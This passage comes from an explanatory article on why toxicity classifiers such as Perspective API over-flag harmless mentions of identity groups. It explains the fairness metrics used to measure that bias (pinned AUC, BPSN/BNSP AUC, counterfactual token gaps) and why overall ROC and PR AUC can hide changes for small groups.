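# Data augmentation against identity bias in toxicity classifiers, and its effect on overall accuracy

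## Why toxicity classifiers flag harmless mentions of identity groups

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that scores how likely readers are to find a text rude, disrespectful or hateful. News sites and social networks use these models to screen more comments than their staff could read. One of the best known is Perspective API, made by Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) reports that Perspective API received 500 million requests a day in 2021.

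Early versions of these classifiers gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In the training data, some identity terms (words for demographic groups, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "deaf") appeared far more often in abusive comments than in other comments, so the models learned to treat the words themselves as a sign of abuse. One remedy is data augmentation, in which engineers add training examples that are either real harmless text containing the terms or copies of existing sentences with one term swapped for another. Evaluating this remedy requires measuring both the gaps between groups and the classifier's accuracy across all comments.

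### From text to score to decision

A toxicity classifier takes a piece of text, usually a single comment, and returns a score between 0 and 1, or several scores where the service rates insults, threats and profanity separately. The people who run a site choose a threshold, and their software flags every comment that scores above it. A comment that scores 0.62 is flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

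Engineers have mostly built such models in one of two ways. Training from scratch starts with a network whose internal weights are random and adjusts them, batch by batch, until the scores come close to the labels that human raters gave the training comments. Whatever such a network picks up about English, it picks up from those comments. Fine-tuning starts instead with a pretrained model such as BERT, which Google first trained on a large body of general text, and then runs the same kind of adjustment on the labelled comments. Pretraining exposes the model to "gay" in ordinary prose, which ought to help, though skewed comments can still pull the word towards abuse during fine-tuning. (A more recent option is to skip the labelled comments and simply ask a large language model whether a text is hateful.)

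### How a word becomes evidence

The clearest account of what went wrong comes from Jigsaw itself. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, examined a classifier that they had trained on comments from Wikipedia Talk Pages, where the encyclopedia's editors argue about articles. It was a convolutional neural network, a kind of text model that predates BERT. They drew up a list of 51 identity terms and compared how often each one appeared in the toxic comments with how often it appeared overall. Some of their counts:

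| Identity term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 6.0 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5.0 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4.0 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2.0 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.9 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |

The ratio does the damage. In the test comments that Dixon and colleagues held back from training, 9.6% are toxic, and the training comments should be close to that. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a comment is toxic once we know it contains "gay":

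P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

More than half of the comments containing "gay" are toxic, compared with fewer than one in ten comments overall. The same calculation gives about 6% for "heterosexual". Training adjusts a model to match the labels, and on these figures it matches them better if it raises the score of every comment that contains "gay".

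In the Talk Page data, 58% of comments containing "gay" are toxic, which explains why a classifier would give the word a high score but doesn't fully explain how high. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, reported that a baseline toxicity classifier scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. The sentences differ by one word, so that word accounts for the whole difference. But the other 42% of comments containing "gay" are not toxic, and a model that made proper use of the surrounding words should have put "Some people are gay" among them.

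Dixon and colleagues attribute the bias to overfitting. Their networks could use context, but the training data had too few harmless examples for them to learn to do so. The counts support this explanation. About 640 of the 127,820 training comments contain "gay", and by the arithmetic above perhaps 270 of those are harmless; for "queer", around 40 are. Misclassifying a few dozen comments barely raises the training loss, which is also why adding non-toxic examples reduces the bias. Length adds to the problem, because toxic comments tend to be short, and so are harmless sentences like "Some people are gay".

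The origin of the skew is less settled. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) suggest several possible causes: the make-up of the online population, prejudice among the raters, and the method of choosing which comments to label. Some of the skew surely arises because people do attack gay people and Muslims online. A perfectly representative sample would also have that skew, so more careful sampling would not remove it. But some samples are also flawed. Hartmann and colleagues mention a collection of hateful tweets in which a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and a single author wrote 90% of the racist ones. In HateXplain, a research collection of short posts, they found that 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for marginalised groups were labelled hate speech. A model trained on that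 collection would rarely see those words in a harmless setting.

### Two collections of comments

Most experiments on augmentation use one of two datasets. One is the Wikipedia Talk Page data, which has 127,820 comments for training and 31,866 for testing. Human raters marked a comment as toxic if it was so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it was likely to drive a reader out of the discussion, and as non-toxic otherwise. The raters did not record whom a comment was about, so researchers have to search for identity terms to find comments about a group, and they miss any that refer to the group in other words.

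Civil Comments, which Borkan and colleagues introduced in 2019, is more than ten times as large, with 1,804,875 comments from online comment forums, of which 8.00% are toxic. For about 450,000 of them, raters also noted which identities the comment refers to, so a comment about "same-sex marriage" can count as a comment about gay people even if it contains no word from a list of identity terms. These 450,000 are not a random sample, because Borkan and colleagues used earlier models to select some of them so that raters would see identities often enough to make the labeling worthwhile.

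The toxicity rate varies with the group under discussion. It is 13.68% for comments about women, 15.03% for men, 21.29% for transgender people and 28.38% for gay and lesbian people. The rate for heterosexual people is 22.77%, which suggests that attacks on minorities don't fully explain the skew. Arguments about sexuality may turn toxic whichever orientation they mention, though this rate is somewhat rough because it comes from only 1,291 comments. A large majority of the comments about each group are still harmless. A classifier that flagged every comment about gay and lesbian people would be wrong about nearly 7,900 of the 10,997.

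### Measuring errors on ten comments

Ten invented comments with invented scores are enough to define the measures that the rest of the literature relies on.

| Comment | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| You are an idiot and everybody here knows it | toxic | 0.96 |
| I am a gay man | non-toxic | 0.90 |
| Shut up, you pathetic liar | toxic | 0.85 |
| What a stupid, worthless edit | toxic | 0.70 |
| My Muslim neighbours are hosting a dinner | non-toxic | 0.60 |
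| People like you should not be allowed to vote | toxic | 0.40 |
| I disagree with the second paragraph | non-toxic | 0.30 |
| That source is out of date | non-toxic | 0.20 |
| Thanks for fixing the table | non-toxic | 0.10 |
| The article needs a map | non-toxic | 0.05 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the top five comments. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of toxic comments that it flags, here three out of four, or 0.75. The false positive rate is the share of non-toxic comments that it flags, here two out of six, or 0.33. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, here three out of five, or 0.60.

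Both false positives are harmless mentions of a group. Raising the threshold to 0.95 removes them, but it also misses two of the three toxic comments that the classifier had caught, and the true positive rate drops to 0.25. No threshold catches all four toxic comments without flagging either mention, because the classifier doesn't score every toxic comment above both mentions.

ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a classifier ranks toxic comments above non-toxic ones, without relying on a single threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area equals the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one, so the share of pairs ordered correctly gives its value. For example, four toxic and six non-toxic comments make 24 pairs. The toxic comment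 at 0.96 ranks above all six non-toxic ones, those at 0.85 and 0.70 rank above five each, and the one at 0.40 ranks above four. The classifier therefore orders 20 of the 24 pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.83. A perfect classifier gets 1, and one that scores at random gets about 0.5.

PR AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at the rank of each toxic comment. In the table, the toxic comments rank first, third, fourth and sixth, where precision is 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/6, so the average is 0.77.

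ROC AUC and PR AUC diverge when toxic comments are rare, as they are on real sites. Suppose each of the six non-toxic comments occurred ten times, with the same scores. Toxic comments would then make up about 6% of the total, a little below the rate in Civil Comments. ROC AUC stays at 0.83 because the proportion of correct pairs is the same, and the false positive rate stays at 0.33. But the number of false positives rises from two to 20, so precision at the 0.5 threshold falls from 0.60 to 0.13. PR AUC falls from 0.77 to 0.39. A moderator reviewing the flagged comments would notice the lower precision, which ROC AUC doesn't reflect.

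Both numbers measure how well the classifier ranks the whole test set, regardless of group. The group-specific measures apply the same counting to chosen subsets of the comments.

### Biased scores and unfair uses

Dixon and colleagues distinguish unintended bias from unfairness, which people often conflate when they talk about "biased AI". Every toxicity classifier has an intended bias, because it is designed to score toxic comments higher than others. By their definition, it also has an unintended bias if it performs better for comments containing some identity terms than for comments containing others. They use "unfairness" to mean the effect on people, which depends on what the site does with the scores.

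The same toxicity scores can have different effects depending on how a site uses them. A model might score comments containing the word "gay" above a threshold whether or not they are toxic. If the site deletes everything above the threshold, its users will struggle to discuss any subject in which the word comes up naturally. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" are published sooner, and people who wrote about something else have to wait longer. If the site publishes each reviewed batch all at once, perhaps no writer is worse off.

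Sites differ in how much of their moderation they automate. Hartmann and colleagues describe some that show the score to human moderators as guidance, and others that send moderators only the comments scoring close to the threshold. Small blogs may set a cut-off and have software delete comments automatically. Jigsaw advises against this last use, which does the most harm to people who write harmless comments, but it is also the cheapest because it needs no staff.

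Toxicity classifiers can wrongly flag the people a moderation system is meant to protect. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through a widely used scoring service. The service rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Identity terms are probably only part of the reason, since reclaimed slurs and mock insults would also raise the scores. A rule that automatically deletes high-scoring posts would remove the tweets whatever the cause.

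### Whether current classifiers still do it

The "Some people are gay" scores are from 2018, but two audits from 2025 found that the commercial services still had this well-known fault.

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested the moderation services of OpenAI, Perspective, Google Cloud and Clarifai on identity-labelled comments from Jigsaw's data. For each kind of identity, they compared the share of comments flagged for a majority group, such as heterosexual people, with the share flagged for all other groups combined. The gap was widest for sexual orientation on every service. OpenAI had the largest such gap, at 0.132, compared with 0.074 for gender, 0.051 for ethnicity and 0.033 for disability.

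These are gaps in flag rates, which should differ somewhat if the comments differ in toxicity. In Civil Comments as a whole, comments about gay people are toxic 5.6 percentage points more often than comments about heterosexual people, so even a perfect classifier would show a gap of about 0.06. OpenAI's gap is more than twice that, which suggests bias but falls well short of proving it. The gaps are also a poor guide to which service is best. Google's service had the smallest gaps, close to those of a coin-flipping baseline that Achara and Chhabra included, but it flagged far more comments overall than the other three. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 improved Perspective's result and worsened Google's.

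Hartmann and colleagues provide firmer evidence from a 2024 test of five commercial services. They used pairs of sentences that differed only in the identity term, so neither topic nor tone could explain a difference in score. All five services gave higher scores to sentences with terms for LGBTQIA+ people than to those with the matching term for the dominant group. For "gay", the average difference was 0.24. One of the five was Perspective, which Achara and Chhabra describe as a BERT-based model, so pretraining had evidently not removed the bias. Amazon's service had the strongest bias against Muslim and Jewish terms. Google's service labelled 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people toxic, although half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have mislabelled at least 185 of the 200 harmless statements.

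Large language models that classify on instruction alone vary widely in how often they flag harmless statements about identity groups. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six open models from 2023 and 2024 on a hundred harmless statements from ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-generated sentences about demographic groups. OLMo-2-7B flagged 1% of them, but it also missed 72% of the toxic statements. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 94%, which cannot be attributed to identity bias alone, because the model flagged an average of 85% of harmless material across seven benchmarks, most of which have nothing to do with identity groups. Hu does not break the results down by group.

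The newest models are less prone to this fault. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (September 2026), Wang and Song tested four current language models on HateCheck, a suite of short test sentences, many of which exist in identical versions for seven groups. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. When Wang and Song compared only identical sentences, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8). Most of the false positives involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. The result may not carry over to real comments, because simple template sentences are an easy test and HateCheck has been public since 2021. The gaps that remained with identical wording were mainly in missed hate speech. Two of the four models missed hateful statements about women more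 often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

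## How differences between identity groups are measured

The most direct way to compare identity groups is to count a classifier's mistakes on each one. Dixon and colleagues wrote templates such as "I am [identity]" and "I hate all [identity]", filled them with 50 identity terms, and compared the error rates across terms. Researchers have since proposed many other measures, largely because error counts depend on things other than the classifier, such as the choice of threshold.

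### Error rates at a chosen threshold

Dixon and colleagues put the variation between terms into two numbers:

False positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

False negative equality difference = Σₜ |FNR − FNRₜ|

FPR is the false positive rate on the whole template set, and FPRₜ is the rate on sentences that contain term t. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of toxic sentences the classifier misses. Both sums are zero when every term has the same error rates, a condition called equality of odds.

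Suppose a classifier flags 40% of the harmless sentences containing "gay", 15% of those containing "Muslim" and 5% of those containing "straight", with equal numbers of each. The overall rate is 20%, so the false positive equality difference is 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.40. The low rate for "straight" adds almost as much to the total as the high rate for "gay", because the metric ignores whether a group's rate is above or below the overall rate.

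The sum also grows with the number of terms. Six terms with the same spread of rates would give 0.80, even though no group would be worse off. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, criticised both equality differences for this, and dividing by the number of terms fixes it. Without that step, the figures are hard to interpret. Dixon and colleagues report 74.13 for their original classifier, but a single model tested on 50 terms could score at most 50, because each term contributes at most 1. They trained each model ten times, so the figure is probably a total over ten runs, or about 0.15 per term in each run.

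The choice of threshold is harder to fix. Dixon and colleagues used the equal error rate threshold, at which a classifier's false positive and false negative rates on ordinary Wikipedia comments are the same. This is a reasonable neutral choice, but sites can use other thresholds, and the gap between groups of comments can depend heavily on which one they use. In the ten invented comments, the false positive rates for harmless mentions of a group and for other harmless comments differ by 100 percentage points at a threshold of 0.5 and are equal at 0.95.

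Published results often leave the threshold unclear. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Jigsaw's Perspective API, and found that researchers chose thresholds study by study and often didn't report them. Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions or publishing a list of changes, so a threshold of 0.5 could mean different things in different years.

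### Pinned AUC and its flaw

ROC AUC can be calculated without choosing a threshold, but calculating it separately for each group can miss the bias entirely. Dixon and colleagues showed this with a simulated classifier that gives much higher scores to every comment containing "short" than to comments containing "tall" or "average". Within each group, toxic comments still mostly score higher than harmless ones, so all three groups have an AUC of 0.93. Pooling the groups lowers the AUC to 0.79, which reveals a problem without identifying the affected group.

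Their solution was pinned AUC. For each term t, they mixed a sample of the comments containing the term with an equally large sample of the whole test set, and calculated ROC AUC on the mixture:

pDₜ = s(Dₜ) + s(D), with |s(Dₜ)| = |s(D)|

pinned AUCₜ = AUC(pDₜ)

Here D is the full set, Dₜ is the part containing the term, and s means taking a sample. In the simulation, pinned AUC is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two words, so the lower value identifies the affected group.

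In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon et al., 2019), the same team, joined by Daniel Borkan, advised against using pinned AUC on real data. They took the template set, in which half the sentences for every term are toxic, and randomly deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay". That left 1,136 of the 1,514 "gay" sentences, two thirds of them toxic. For the first version of Perspective's toxicity model, the pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 on the original set to 0.91 on the altered one, although the model had not changed.

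The rise follows from how AUC counts pairs. A pinned set contains four kinds of pair, and pinned AUC is the average of their four AUCs, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind. Deleting harmless "gay" sentences changes the weights:

| Toxic sentence from | Harmless sentence from | Share of pairs before | Share of pairs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gay" sentences | "gay" sentences | 25% | 23% |
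| "gay" sentences | general sample | 25% | 34% |
| general sample | "gay" sentences | 25% | 17% |
| general sample | general sample | 25% | 26% |

The model's errors were concentrated in the third row, where it had to rank harmless "gay" sentences below toxic sentences about other people. Its AUC on those pairs was 0.57, compared with 0.98 or more in the first two rows. Cutting the third row's share from 25% to 17% is enough to explain the improvement.

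Dixon and colleagues' results still hold, because their template set has the same proportion of toxic examples for every term. The measure would be misleading on real comments, where that proportion varies. In Civil Comments, comments about gay people are toxic about twice as often as comments about women, so the weights would differ between the two groups regardless of how the classifier performed.

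### Separate AUCs for each kind of error

The remedy is to report the parts instead of their average. Borkan and colleagues split the test set into the subgroup g, meaning the comments that mention a given identity, and the background, meaning all the others. They write D⁺ and D⁻ for the toxic and non-toxic background comments, and D⁺_g and D⁻_g for the toxic and non-toxic subgroup comments. The three measures are then:

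Subgroup AUC = AUC(D⁻_g + D⁺_g)

BPSN AUC = AUC(D⁺ + D⁻_g)

BNSP AUC = AUC(D⁻ + D⁺_g)

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative" and BNSP for "background negative, subgroup positive", where "positive" means toxic. A low BPSN AUC means that harmless comments about the group score higher than toxic comments about other things, which produces false positives at many thresholds. A low BNSP AUC means that toxic comments about the group score lower than harmless comments about other things, so the classifier is likely to miss them. Each measure compares toxic comments from one set with harmless comments from the other, so changing the number of either doesn't change its expected value.

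In the ten invented comments, the two harmless comments that mention a group score 0.90 and 0.60, and the four toxic background comments score 0.96, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.40. One toxic comment scores above the first harmless mention and three score above the second, so the classifier orders four of the eight pairs correctly. This gives a BPSN AUC of 0.5, no better than chance, while the overall ROC AUC is 0.83. BNSP AUC can't be calculated because none of the toxic comments mentions a group.

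Borkan and colleagues added the average equality gap (AEG) for differences too small to put comments in the wrong order. It compares toxic comments with toxic comments:

Positive AEG = ½ − P(a random toxic background comment scores higher than a random toxic subgroup comment)

Negative AEG is the same calculation on non-toxic comments. Both range from −0.5 to 0.5. Zero means that neither side tends to score higher, and a value above zero means that the subgroup does. (Borkan and colleagues also write the gap as an integral of the difference in true positive rates over all thresholds. As printed, that formula has the opposite sign, and the values they report follow the version above.)

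To show how the measures behave, they simulated seven patterns of scores:

| Subgroup scores compared with background | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive AEG | Negative AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly higher | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Much higher | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Much higher, and mostly toxic comments | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Much lower | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
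| Toxic and harmless closer together | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| More spread out, no overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| More spread out, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

When the subgroup's scores are much higher, subgroup AUC stays at 1.0 because the classifier still separates toxic from harmless comments within the group, but BPSN AUC falls to 0.76. A downward shift leaves BPSN AUC at 1.0 and lowers BNSP AUC instead. These measures don't change when most of the subgroup's comments are toxic, so they don't have the flaw of pinned AUC.

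The average equality gap detects small shifts in scores but is a poor measure of their size. It is 0.42 for the slight shift, where a single threshold still works almost perfectly for everyone, and it can't exceed 0.50 for any shift. As Czarnowska and colleagues point out, it measures how likely one group is to score higher, not by how much. None of the five measures changes when one group's scores are more spread out, as long as the scores of toxic and non-toxic comments don't overlap. Yet a site with a very high threshold would then catch a larger share of the attacks on that group than of other toxic comments.

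On the template set, the first version of Perspective's model had a BPSN AUC of 0.43 for "homosexual", 0.57 for "gay" and 0.67 for "lesbian". A value below 0.5 means a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" usually outscored a toxic sentence without it. Subgroup AUC was at least 0.98 for all three terms, so the model distinguished insults from harmless remarks about gay people but scored both too high.

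With many groups, people want a single number. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), which tests compressed language models, combines each AUC across N groups with a power mean:

M_p = ((1/N) Σₛ mₛᵖ)^(1/p)

Here mₛ is the AUC for group s. A negative p gives more weight to the groups with the lowest AUCs. For BPSN AUCs of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.50, the ordinary average is 0.80, but the power mean with p = −5 is 0.61. A reader can't tell from the 0.61 which group is at 0.50, and Czarnowska and colleagues recommend reporting every group's result.

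AUCs also depend only on the order of the scores, so BPSN AUC can improve even when more harmless comments score above a site's cutoff for deletion, such as 0.99. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a compact version of BERT on Civil Comments, then trained it again with more weight on the rarer groups. BPSN AUC for comments about gay and lesbian people rose from 0.80 to 0.92, but the share of harmless comments about them scoring above 0.99 rose from zero to 4.3%. That is only about four comments, since the test set has 129 about this group, including toxic ones, but the same thing happened with comments about white people and about Muslims.

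Surana also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's scores match the actual share of toxic comments. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the comments it scores at 0.8 are toxic. The first model's average calibration error was 0.010 on background comments and between 0.039 and 0.144 on the identity groups. Some of that difference is probably noise, which tends to raise this measure. The highest error comes from only 83 comments about Jewish people, spread over 15 score bands.

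### Swapping the identity term

A group's comments differ from other comments in more than the identity term, so a low BPSN AUC doesn't prove that the term is to blame. Garg and colleagues took a more direct approach: change the term, leave the rest of the sentence alone, and see how far the score moves. For a sentence x with score f(x), let Φ(x) be the set of versions with the term swapped. The counterfactual token fairness (CTF) gap is the average difference in score:

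CTF gap(x) = average over x′ in Φ(x) of |f(x) − f(x′)|

The gap for a test set is the average over all the sentences that contain an identity term.

Garg and colleagues' baseline classifier scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98. Replacing "gay" with "Muslim", "Jewish" and "straight" gave scores of 0.46, 0.28 and 0.02, which differ from the original score by 0.52, 0.70 and 0.96. The counterfactual token fairness (CTF) gap for the sentence is the average of these differences, 0.73. The gap is 0.55 starting from the "straight" version and 0.38 starting from either of the other two, so a test set made up of these four sentences would have a gap of 0.51. The same classifier's gap was 0.140 on real harmless comments from an internet forum, so "Some people are gay" is an extreme case.

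Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, used a variance instead. They put all the versions of a sentence into one set, calculated the variance of the scores Cᵢ within each set, and averaged over the N sets:

Average counterfactual variance = (1/N) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ)

For the four scores above, the mean is 0.435 and the variance is 0.12. Squaring gives outliers more influence, and "gay" alone accounts for 60% of the variance. The measure has no natural scale, and Sturman and colleagues recommend it mainly for comparing models. It also doesn't show which group has the high scores, so they report it alongside each group's average score on safe and on unsafe text. *When to Invoke* (2026) uses a similar within-template measure for language models that judge veiled hate speech.

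Both measures show how consistent a classifier's scores are, regardless of whether the scores are correct. A classifier that gave every sentence a score of 0.5 would have a CTF gap and a counterfactual variance of zero, even though it could not tell toxic sentences from harmless ones. The measures are also valid only if the swapped sentence deserves the same score as the original, which is not always true of insults.

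### Equal scores without equal error rates

A classifier can pass every swap test and still make more mistakes on comments that mention one group than on those that mention another. Suppose comments mentioning Muslims are mostly about immigration, comments mentioning gay people are mostly about marriage, and the classifier replaces every identity term with the same placeholder before scoring. Swapping terms then never changes the score. But if the classifier mistakes heated arguments about immigration for abuse, it will flag more harmless comments mentioning Muslims than harmless comments mentioning gay people.

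Garg and colleagues note that the reverse is also possible. A classifier could label every comment in this test set correctly, giving both groups error rates of zero, and still give an absurd score to a comment about gay immigrants. The error rates would not show this because the test set has no such comments.

In *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) demonstrated the first case with a simple model that guesses people's occupations from the words in their online biographies. They set the model's weights for gendered words to zero, which reduced the swap gap to zero for every occupation. But for most occupations, the model still recognised men and women at different rates, because other words in a biography are also associated with gender.

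The two approaches can give opposite results about which group is worse off. When Chen and colleagues trained BERT on Civil Comments, it caught toxic comments about women 2.8 percentage points less often than toxic comments about men. When they swapped the gendered words within comments, it caught the female versions 2.3 points more often than the male ones. Both gaps are small, but they may differ in direction because attacks on women use subtler language, which the model's greater sensitivity to female words only partly offsets.

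### Templates and real comments

Dixon and colleagues' template set contains 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, with about 1,500 for each identity term. Its main advantage is that every term appears in the same sentences and the right label is obvious, so any difference in a classifier's results between terms must come from the terms themselves. The set can therefore be used both to compare error rates between groups and to test whether swapping one term for another changes the classifier's output.

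A large set of template sentences can still have little variety. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, translated Dixon and colleagues' shortest templates into Dutch and filled them with 85 identity terms. This produced 2,890 sentences but only 34 contexts, all as simple as "hug [identity]" or "destroy [identity]". A classifier can do well on these and still fail on sarcasm, quotations or long arguments. Templates also don't cover comments that refer to a group without using a listed term.

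Borkan and colleagues tested the same Perspective models on templates and on Civil Comments, and found lower AUCs and larger differences between groups on the real comments. The weakest groups were mostly the same in both tests. However, the first version's BPSN AUC for "black" was 0.99 on the templates, which suggests little bias towards high scores, while on real comments Black people were among the groups with the strongest such bias. Comment length also mattered. For comments of under 100 characters about gay and lesbian people, the first version's scores for toxic and harmless comments overlapped almost completely.

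In real comments, topic, tone and identity term vary together, so a low BPSN AUC might mean that the classifier overreacts to a word or that people discuss the group in ways that are hard to judge. If the raters who labeled the comments are prejudiced against a group, a classifier that copies their labels will look accurate. Small groups may also have too few toxic examples for a stable score. In Surana's test set of 20,000 comments, this was true of the BNSP AUC for four of the eight groups, including Muslims and gay and lesbian people. A larger sample would help, and Surana used only about a ninth of Civil Comments.

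Swapping identity terms in real comments combines some of the advantages of templates and unaltered comments. Garg and colleagues swapped terms only in comments of about ten words or fewer, because swaps in longer ones often produce nonsense. For harmless text, their baseline's CTF gap was similar on real comments (0.140) and templates (0.180). For toxic text, it was 0.241 on real comments and only 0.061 on templates. Toxic templates contain an explicit insult that the classifier can detect whatever the identity term, whereas in some real attacks the identity term is what makes the comment toxic.

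Perspective, the source of many of these measurements, shuts down at the end of 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can calculate group AUCs from these scores wherever the text has identity and toxicity labels. Calculating a CTF gap also requires scores for the swapped sentences, and no new scores will be available after the shutdown.

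## Why overall ROC AUC and PR AUC can hide what happens to a group

Comments about any one group make up a small part of most test sets, so a classifier can become much better or much worse on those comments while its overall ROC AUC changes only in the third decimal place. Studies of data augmentation often report that the gaps between groups shrank while overall accuracy hardly changed, but the overall figure doesn't show whether accuracy changed for a particular group.

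### Four kinds of pair

ROC AUC compares a random toxic comment with a random non-toxic one. Let p be the subgroup's share of the toxic comments and q its share of the non-toxic ones. The random toxic comment then comes from the subgroup with probability p, and the random non-toxic comment comes from it with probability q. The two draws are independent, so there are four kinds of pair, and the overall AUC is the average of their AUCs, weighted by how often each kind occurs:

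AUC = (1−p)(1−q) · background AUC + (1−p)q · BPSN AUC + p(1−q) · BNSP AUC + pq · subgroup AUC

*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) gives the formula for any number of groups, and *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of medical data, gives the two-group case in the same four terms. The ten invented comments can be used to check the formula. None of the toxic comments mentions a group, so p is 0, and two of the six harmless ones do, so q is 1/3. The background AUC is 1 and the BPSN AUC is 0.5, so the overall AUC is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.83, which matches the value from counting the pairs directly.

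In that example, a third of the non-toxic comments mention a group, but the share is far smaller in real data. In Civil Comments, about 3,120 of the 144,400 toxic comments and 7,880 of the 1,660,500 non-toxic ones are about gay and lesbian people, so p ≈ 2.16% and q ≈ 0.47%.

| Toxic comment from | Non-toxic comment from | Measure | Weight in overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| background | background | background AUC | 97.37% |
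| background | subgroup | BPSN AUC | 0.46% |
| subgroup | background | BNSP AUC | 2.15% |
| subgroup | subgroup | subgroup AUC | 0.01% |

Suppose augmentation raises the group's BPSN AUC from 0.60 to 0.90. This is a very large improvement, roughly equal to the one Borkan and colleagues measured for "gay" on template sentences between two versions of Perspective's model. It adds 0.30 × 0.0046, or about 0.0014, to the overall AUC. If BNSP AUC also falls by 0.05, because the classifier now misses more attacks on gay people, the overall AUC drops by about 0.0011. The net gain is about 0.0003, and most papers round their AUCs to three decimal places or fewer.

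The two kinds of error also have unequal weights in the overall AUC. Comments about gay people are toxic more often than average, so they make up a larger share of toxic comments than of harmless ones, and a change in BNSP AUC affects the overall AUC 4.6 times as much as an equal change in BPSN AUC. Augmentation mainly aims to reduce false positives, which lower BPSN AUC. If a new model gained 0.30 on BPSN AUC and lost 0.07 on BNSP AUC, the overall AUC would fall slightly, though many people would consider the new model better.

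Borkan and colleagues published the counts but not this calculation, and the AUC values in it are invented. The counts understate the group's share because raters looked for identities in only about 450,000 comments. If the remaining 1.35 million mentioned gay people as often, p and q would be about four times as large, and the rise in BPSN AUC would add about 0.005 to the overall AUC. The true figure is probably lower because the 450,000 comments were not a random sample.

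Differences this small are hard to tell from chance. For a test set the size of the Wikipedia one, with 31,866 comments, a standard approximation puts the sampling error of an AUC near 0.96 at about 0.0025, although testing two models on the same comments cancels part of that error. In one test of swapped identity terms, every model had an overall AUC between 0.962 and 0.964. Models this close in overall AUC can still perform differently, because with the weights in the table, two models in that range could differ by 0.43 in BPSN AUC.

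Training a model to maximise overall AUC doesn't remove the problem either. Kallus and Zhou examined risk scores for defendants in the American COMPAS data, where a correct ranking puts people who did not reoffend above people who committed a violent offence. A logistic regression model ranked defendants slightly better within the Black group (AUC 0.737) than within the white group (0.701). But when only the white defendant in a Black-white pair had reoffended, the model ranked the pair correctly just 60% of the time, compared with 81% when only the Black defendant had. RankBoost, an algorithm designed for ranking, left a similar gap, at 60% and 83%.

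### The same change measured by precision

A small group can have a larger effect on precision, because precision depends only on the comments the classifier flags. A sample of 100,000 comments with the same proportions as Civil Comments would contain 8,000 toxic ones. If the classifier catches 5,600 of them at the site's chosen threshold and wrongly flags 1,840 of the 92,000 harmless ones, its true positive rate is 70%, its false positive rate is 2.0%, and its precision is 5,600 / 7,440, or 75.3%.

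About 436 of the harmless comments are about gay people. If the classifier flags half of them, they make up 218 of the 1,840 false alarms, or 12%, although they are only 0.47% of the harmless comments. Suppose augmentation then cuts the group's false positive rate from 50% to 10%:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms about gay people | 218 | 44 |
| All false alarms | 1,840 | 1,666 |
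| Overall false positive rate | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Overall precision | 75.3% | 77.1% |
| Precision on comments about gay people | 35.7% | 73.5% |

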